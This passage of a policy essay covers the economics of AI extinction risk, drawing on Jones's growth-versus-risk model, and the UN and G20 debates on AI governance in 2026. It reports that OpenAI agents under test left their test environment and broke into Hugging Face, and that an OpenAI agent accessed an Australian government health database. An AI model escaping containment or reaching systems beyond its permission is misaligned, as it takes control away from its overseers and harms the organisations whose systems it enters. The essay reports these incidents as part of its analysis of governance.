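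How soon that happens depends on the "curvature" of utility, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar. With a curvature of 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. If *c* is measured as a multiple of what the average American consumes today, the results are:

- **Logarithmic utility:** a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4 and consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent.
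- **Curvature of 2:** a year of life is worth 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57, times today's level. That takes about 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

Both results match those in Jones's paper. The two differ so much because a curvature of 2 puts a ceiling on how good life can get. In these units the average American already has 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would add only one more. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and Jones shows that people should then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

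In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result with a risk that builds up as the economy grows. When curvature is above 1, they find very little tolerance for extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

The size of the risk matters just as much. If *d* is 2 percent instead of 1, Americans should stop at once even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both values "completely made up". His model therefore doesn't establish whether to continue, but it shows which assumptions a decision to continue would require.

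### Why poorer people might accept more risk

Jones observes that people with low incomes would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. He doesn't work out an example, but his formula can be applied to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, with the curvature kept at 2. A year of her life is worth 7 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.5 years of consumption, compared with 6 for the American. She should stop at the same level of consumption as the American, but because she starts lower, she takes about 11.5 years to reach it.

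| Starting consumption | Curvature | Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI growth | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American average (Jones) | 1 | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| American average (Jones) | 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 4% |
| American average (Jones) | 1 or 2 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Half the American average (added illustration) | 2 | 1% | 11.5 | 11% |
| Half the American average (added illustration) | 2 | 2% | 5.4 | 10% |

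This is a better argument than any Kratsios made in New Delhi, and people can accept it while believing that catastrophic risk is real. If rich countries set the world's safety rules to suit themselves, they could deprive poorer people of seven years of very fast growth that those people would rationally have chosen.

AI could also lengthen lives, which strengthens the argument. In a second version of his model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. With a curvature of 2, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Poorer countries have the most to gain from longer lives, since life expectancy in Nigeria, for instance, is about 55 years. But many early deaths there are from diseases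 that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so much of the gain doesn't require better AI.

The formula fails for the poorest people. With a curvature of 2, the benefit of being alive falls to zero at one seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula implies that people would be better off dead, which is absurd. Logarithmic utility avoids this problem, but it implies that someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as an American should want AI growth to continue for almost 80 years, even though that would carry a 55 percent chance of extinction.

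Some evidence also suggests that poorer people don't want to take much more risk. The economists Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that, outside the United States, the value people place on reducing their risk of death rises roughly in proportion to income. If so, a year of life is worth about the same number of years of consumption everywhere, and poorer people would accept about as much risk as Americans. Jones's formula, with a curvature of 2, makes the value of reducing risk rise more than twice as fast as income at American income levels. Poorer people may well accept somewhat more risk for growth, but the figures of 11.5 and 4.5 years probably exaggerate the difference.

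### Who gets to take the gamble

A person who takes a dangerous job for better pay risks mainly her own life, but everyone has to face the same extinction risk. In the example, Americans want to stop after 4.5 years and poorer people want to go on for another seven, so they can't both get what they want. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an online commentary, notes that the analysis assumes society can decide collectively and calls this "a big if". In practice, a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions.

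A poorer country that wants faster progress therefore has as much reason to seek a say in global AI decisions as one that wants a pause. Malawi would lose the growth it wanted if the United States and China agreed to stop AI development, and would bear a risk it might not have chosen if they raced ahead. Jones's argument can justify a looser global rule, but not leaving the decision to each country.

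Jones also assumes that everyone gets the growth. Someone at half the American level should accept a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent only if AI raises her consumption by more than 2.5 percent a year. If most of the profits go to American and Chinese companies, she may get less than that. If Abungu and colleagues are right that AI will take away her country's export jobs, she may get nothing. In either case she should reject the risk, even if she would accept it for a larger gain.

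Governments could also try to make AI safer, an option that Jones left out of his first paper. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people care only about those already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones had to guess. Waiting for safer systems may also make sense. Houlden extended the model from Jones's first paper in an online piece, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and found, after correcting an error in his code, that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

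One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly a hundred times the Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed. Rich countries should pay for most of this work, because they can afford it and, if Jones is right, they value safety more. They could also pay poorer countries to accept slower progress in frontier AI, for example by financing electricity and computing power. Since 1991, rich countries have similarly paid into a fund that helps poorer countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

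### Disasters short of extinction

A disaster that humanity survives could reverse Jones's result, because it might kill a larger share of people in poorer countries. Jones treats a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1 percent of people, since each person faces the same odds. Suppose AI disasters such as engineered pandemics expose Americans to a 1 percent risk of death each year, but expose people who consume half as much to a 3 percent risk. With the same growth and a curvature of 2, the poorer group should want to stop after about two years, sooner than the Americans.

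The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how unequal the harm might be. By early 2022 about three quarters of people in rich countries had received a vaccine, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed some 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. Younger populations protected many poorer countries, because Covid-19 mainly killed the old, but an engineered virus might kill the young as well.

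Many people would also reject Jones's equivalence. Losing 1 percent of the population is terrible, but the other 99 percent can rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to rebuild. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify more caution.

### Spreading existing AI and advancing the frontier

Jones treats growth and danger as coming from a single technology. For poorer countries, much of the growth could come from using AI that already exists, while most of the extinction risk comes from building more capable systems. A clinic that starts using an existing model to read eye scans adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of AI. Poorer countries have often grown quickly by adopting existing technology. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, largely with technology invented elsewhere.

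This distinction greatly changes the calculation. Suppose AI could add ten percentage points to yearly growth in a country at half the American level. Eight points come from spreading existing models and two from new frontier models, which carry all of the 1 percent extinction risk. Frontier models then add two points of growth for each point of risk, less than the 2.5 that people in that country need. They should want to adopt existing AI as fast as possible and stop frontier development at once. If frontier models provided five of the ten points, they should want development to continue for a while. Nobody knows how the growth would really split between existing and frontier models, but the split matters more to poorer countries than the total.

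The benefits of wider access to AI can't be completely separated from the risks. Wider use of open-weight models gives more people the chance to misuse them. Customers in poorer countries also help pay for the next frontier model when they buy access to the current one. And today's cheap models exist because companies advanced the frontier a few years ago. If progress had stopped in 2023, a nurse who speaks Tigrinya would have a worse translation tool than she has now, and it would probably cost more to run.

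These points count more against a permanent halt than against a pause or a safety test. Many people in poorer countries don't yet use the models that exist, mostly because they lack electricity, money or skills, so a one-year delay in frontier development would harm them little at first, but more as they caught up.

An international rule could reflect this difference by covering only the training and release of the most capable models, so that a hospital in Malawi could keep using every older model without asking permission.

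## The United Nations debates of September 2026 and what followed

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Events that summer had made the subject hard to avoid. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

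On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he also wanted independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him publicly, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

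Roytburg also reports that shortly before the Assembly met, more than 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for binding rules to make advanced AI safe. Their countries make up little more than a tenth of the UN's members, and neither the United States nor China supported the idea.

### Trump at the General Assembly

Secretary-General Guterres opened the debate on September 22 by asking for "responsible pacing of AI" and a future without killer robots. Less than an hour later, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he said his government would now call "super intelligence". Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, also quotes Trump's claim that the people who had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming" were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

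His other reasons concerned American interests. According to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". These reasons did not include the claim that oversight holds back poorer countries, which Kratsios had made in New Delhi in February.

Trump also accepts that somebody may have to control AI companies, provided it is the American government. He told the Assembly that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary. After Amodei's essay, he had written online that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, but also that his administration had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Roytburg notes that Trump singled out Amodei by name. People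 outside the United States, such as a user in Lagos, have no vote on who runs that government.

### The Security Council meeting of September 23

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency and used it to call a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France therefore had to explain why the subject was the Council's business, and it argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get (Center on International Cooperation).

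This is a good reason to discuss misuse but a weaker one to discuss loss of control, which sounds more like an industrial accident than a threat to peace. But on the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. When an American company's software gets into another government's computers, it is a matter for both governments, even if nobody intended it to happen.

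Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, quote Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He told the Security Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe and that people can monitor it and make it act as intended. He wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of power grids and similar systems to share newly found weaknesses.

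According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei's proposals started with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and a way for governments to verify each other's commitments. Verification matters most, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such weapons however people make them but has no inspectors, so a new ban without verification would add little. Trump had told the Assembly a year earlier that his administration would lead an effort to enforce that convention with an AI verification system.

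Yoshua Bengio went further than either executive. He described a danger that no country "can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026) and called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). In July, as co-chair of the Scientific Panel, he had declined to make recommendations of this kind. He is entitled to a personal opinion, but most listeners won't separate it from his role as co-chair. A skeptic can now say that the co-chair of a panel barred from recommending policy has called for the strongest form of governance there is.

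Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned against "fear-based" accounts of AI and science-fiction imagery, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He worried instead about unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, but his dislike of talk of catastrophe didn't stop him from suggesting a binding rule that would require disclosure of the full records of what an AI agent did.

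Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control are "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. This is more careful than Trump's "hoax", because someone who believes the risk is real can still agree with it. Kratsios also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave some grounds for that worry when he said at the same meeting that "the international community must now regulate AI", as it had regulated the atom. But because the United States has a veto in the Council, the Council is the UN body least likely to drift into anything the United States opposes.

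*At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to "attach equal importance to development and security" and emphasized Chinese investment in other regions' AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The ambassador's position was attractive to developing countries but committed China to very little, since a UN framework could contain anything from an annual conference to an inspectorate, and China had just declined to support binding measures.

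The four invited speakers agreed on one modest reform, better reporting of AI incidents. This reform doesn't require governments to agree about the risk of extinction. A prompt report of the next break-in would be as useful to a government that thinks the July one was an ordinary software failure as to one that thinks it was a warning of something worse.

### What developing countries said

Hendrix counts Nigeria among the countries that expressed concern about overregulation, because its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The full passage, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), doesn't mention regulation. Shettima compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He said people could use AI to wage war or to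 improve hospitals, schools and farms, and he attributed much of the anxiety about it to distrust between people.

The knife is a good comparison for misuse of AI but a poor one for loss of control, because a knife stays where the surgeon puts it down, while OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

Shettima came closest to discussing AI safety later in the speech, when he said that no nation can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders. He included cyberattacks among them and said they exploit the gaps between "our national responses". He did not connect this to AI, but it is the usual argument for international cooperation on AI, and fear of AI-assisted hacking led Washington to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

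Other parts of the speech are even further from the American position. Shettima rejected "the false choice between development and climate action" and reaffirmed Nigeria's commitment to the Paris Agreement, so he probably does not share Trump's view of people who warn about both climate and AI. He asked for cheaper loans, debt relief and two permanent African seats on the Security Council. Nigeria wants less fear about AI, but it also wants a stronger role in the international bodies that Trump accuses of imposing a "far-left agenda".

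Argentina's president, Javier Milei, came much closer to a pure technological freedom argument. Hendrix quotes him as saying that state control over AI gives a government "the power to limit what others may create". Milei objects to state control itself, so his argument applies to the US and Argentine governments as well as to the UN. It would also count against the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Kratsios wants governance to be local, whereas Milei's argument would leave very little governance at any level.

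Brazil, by contrast, made Meta stop training AI on Brazilians' posts in 2024, which is the kind of state control Milei dislikes. In July 2026 it was also among the first countries to sign the agreement creating China's AI cooperation organization, while Argentina belongs to the American coalition, Pax Silica. These two neighbors have fairly similar levels of income but have drawn opposite conclusions about regulation and partners, so neither Washington nor Beijing can claim to know what developing countries want as a group.

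Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said he did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". Kratsios could quote this to argue that countries like Bangladesh should buy American technology quickly, and Guterres could quote it to argue for a fund to help them, which has not yet been set up.

Some African researchers were impatient with the whole debate. Hendrix summarizes an article by Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, who wrote that a UN preoccupied with "rogue" agents also needs to protect undersea cables. This is a practical version of the distraction claim. When several cables off West Africa failed in March 2024, people in about a dozen countries, including Nigeria, lost some or all of their internet access, including access to AI models running in foreign data centers. But Munga wants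 the UN to add cables to its agenda, so her complaint doesn't support those who want the UN to have no AI agenda. Alison Gillwald, the founding director of Research ICT Africa, objected to people claiming, without evidence, that AI will be a "great equalizer".

### Who voices the fear

Kratsios had called existential risk an ideological fixation in 2025, and Trump made the same charge more bluntly with the phrase "same people." The charge is about where the belief comes from, which doesn't settle whether it is true. Lawyers for sick smokers make money from the belief that smoking causes cancer, and that belief is true. But motives matter when outsiders have to take a speaker's word. Much of what is known about frontier AI comes from the companies that build it, so it is fair to ask what each speaker could gain.

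| Who | Position in September | Possible gain | What complicates that motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down, with outside evaluators | A general slowdown protects companies already ahead | Evaluators would have access to his own company, and the essay angered the president |
| Altman | Common standards and incident reports | Standards may burden smaller rivals, and talk of great power attracts investors | OpenAI's own agents caused the July incident |
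| Bengio | Licensing | More influence for his research and the Scientific Panel | Licensing would not bring him customers |
| Guterres | More oversight | A larger role for the UN | He was giving his farewell address |
| European signatories | Binding measures | They have few frontier developers to restrain | Their citizens might get new models later |
| Delangue | Openness, without fear | Hugging Face's business depends on open models | He also wants mandatory disclosure |
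| Huang | Fears are overblown | A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips | Existing models also need chips to run |
| Trump | Safety warnings are a hoax | Faster growth and a lead over China | He reached an agreement with China on AI incidents |

Everybody on the list has something to gain, and the two executives have the most. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself). The suspicion is reasonable, because if every laboratory slowed down by half, the leading companies would keep their lead and spend less to do it. His request for independent evaluators is the best answer, because governments would no longer have to rely on his word. If companies slowed down but refused access to outsiders, the suspicion would look much stronger.

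A shared ideology partly explains the fear of AI catastrophe. Many AI safety researchers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often takes unlikely but enormous disasters seriously. Roytburg reports that venture capitalists and Trump's supporters both distrust it. But by September the fear had spread well beyond that movement, and the people who voiced it, including Musk, Xi Jinping and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, did not share an ideology with the movement or with each other. Xi had said in July that governments must prevent loss of control. Zelenskyy, drawing on his experience of war, told the Assembly that AI might soon decide "what happens on the battlefield".

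The July incident is also evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. OpenAI disclosed it even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation, Hugging Face was the victim, and the Scientific Panel published a brief about it just before the Assembly met. A leading company failed to contain its own agents during a test. This isn't proof that AI will end humanity, and the Panel didn't claim it was. According to Borenstein, the Panel's brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

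### What the climate comparison proves

Trump's comparison depends on two claims: that the same people issued both warnings, and that the climate warning was false. The first is true of Guterres, who named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as "three existential threats" days before the session. It is mostly untrue of the most influential people warning about AI. Bengio, Altman and Amodei became prominent through their work on AI, not through climate campaigns.

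The second claim misrepresents the science. Borenstein traces the "12 years" to a UN report from 2018, which said the world could pass 1.5 degrees Celsius of long-term warming in about that time. The report warned of more dangerous weather but did not say that everyone would die. It also said that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the rest of the century. Studies now project that the world will cross the threshold within the next few years, close to the earliest date in the report. Data from the US government's own climate agency also show that the planet has warmed by about 0.45 degrees in the past 12 years, rather than cooled.

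Trump had some grounds for mockery, because some campaigners and politicians had turned the report's date into a deadline for the end of the world. Warnings about AI are being exaggerated in the same way. A scientific panel says that catastrophe is possible but not likely, and speakers then talk about killer robots or, in Barrot's case, HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Exaggerating a warning makes it easier to dismiss. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a "nonissue".

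If the climate warnings were broadly right, that supports believing the AI warnings only up to a point. Scientists have understood since the 19th century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can compare each forecast with a long record of temperatures. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control, or a record of past escapes long enough to calculate the odds. The climate record is a reason to read what a scientific panel wrote before dismissing it, but it doesn't show whether Amodei's forecast of agent swarms is sound. His forecast does include a date, March 2027 at the earliest, but he said only that it could happen, so an uneventful spring that year would not refute it.

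Shettima made a comparison more useful to poorer countries, saying that Africa produces less than 4 percent of greenhouse gas emissions but suffers disproportionately from their effects. African countries are in much the same position with frontier AI. If climate change is the model, they should get involved before richer countries have settled the terms.

### The opponents' motives

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the administration can present any slowdown as a strategic danger because it treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security. Phrases like "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected" also carry a good deal of ideology. The administration's position could still be right, whatever its origins. The United States could lose its lead if it slowed down and China did not, and an American president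 has good reason to care about that.

However, the race with China is only a reason for the United States not to slow down *alone*. If both countries accepted the same limit and could check that the other was keeping to it, neither would fall behind. The strongest argument against an American slowdown is therefore also an argument for talks on an international agreement. The practical difficulty is checking that each side complies. Trump has called opposition to data centers a Chinese psychological operation, and Chinese state media have described American calls for AI safety as a psychological operation too. Elisabeth Siegel of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose article Hendrix summarizes, thinks both accusations arise because nobody can independently verify what AI companies claim.

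That makes it odd for the administration to resist work on common tests and verification. A hawk who distrusts China should want them more than anyone, because the United States could not safely sign any agreement without them. If safety warnings were a Chinese plot or a left-wing hoax, independent tests would be a good way to expose it.

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies lonely in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules. She is right about what leaders say, but the White House is less isolated on commitments than she suggests, because most governments, including China's, did not join the call for binding measures. Being outnumbered also doesn't prove the White House wrong, and neither would being ideological.

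### The channel with China and the speech in Shenzhen

Xi arrived in Washington on the day the Security Council met. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already said that the two countries were discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz). By the end of the visit, Trump and Xi had agreed to continue their dialogue on AI and to have a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents (Hendrix). By November the two governments were moving ahead with formal talks.

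The agreement was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety warnings are a hoax. A government doesn't set up an emergency line with its main rival to discuss something it believes will never happen. The channel is also a small part of what Altman, Amodei and Bengio had asked the Security Council for a few days earlier. The administration accepted it as a bilateral arrangement after rejecting new global structures.

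Two countries can act faster and speak more candidly than 193, but other countries learn nothing from a bilateral channel. If an American company's AI agents got into Bangladesh's tax system, Washington might tell Beijing if it thought the incident threatened national security, but it would have no duty to tell Dhaka. Australia, as a close American ally, can at least expect to be told. A poorer country would need either its own treaty with Washington, for which it has very little to offer in exchange, or a reporting system open to all.

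Trump had been calling warnings about AI a hoax eight weeks earlier, but his language was milder when he visited China in November. Speaking in Shenzhen to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, he said of AI, "It's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," and added that governments had to manage those elements very carefully. He then said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports.

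"Some bad elements" is a much better starting point than "hoax" because it allows discussion of which elements are bad and who should manage them. An objection to regulation that would "control and stifle" AI also leaves room for regulation that does neither. But Trump called all of it "globalist" in advance. A shared definition of an AI incident would hardly stifle anyone, and he did not indicate whether he would consider it globalist.

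### The G20 and the Miami summit

The United States has used its G20 chairmanship this year to keep the group from creating new bodies to oversee AI. Before a two-day meeting that opened in North Carolina on September 1, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set any up. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), Altman and Huang attended in person and Musk by video. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public trust. Three weeks later, Altman asked the Security Council for common international standards.

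Stan calls the American argument procedural. Washington asks only that nobody build an institution that could write rules, and it offers none of its own to replace those it dislikes. That is fairly easy to achieve in the G20, which works by consensus. A single member can block a new body, so the American government gets what it wants even if the leaders agree on nothing.

The G20 already has a body of this kind, the Financial Stability Board, which its leaders created in 2009 after the financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. The board studies dangers that cross borders and recommends standards that members then put into their own laws, but it can't fine a bank or overrule a government. Its chair told G20 finance ministers around the time of the North Carolina meeting that cyberattacks using AI are the most immediate threat to financial stability. An AI body like this would fall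 well short of centralized control, though it might still influence rules in countries that had no part in writing them.

Poorer countries would have their own reason to be wary of a new G20 institution. South Africa is the Financial Stability Board's only African member country, and most of the world's poorest states have no seat at the G20 except through the African Union. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. A new G20 institution might therefore exclude poorer countries, which is the problem the UN's Global Dialogue was supposed to solve. The American request would protect them from this only by accident, since it offers them no other place to be heard.

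As of early December 2026, it is too soon to say whether the leaders' statement from the Miami summit, due in the middle of the month, will mention AI oversight. An American success might not last, because Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that he wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. He announced this in the same week as a new AI defense partnership with the United States.
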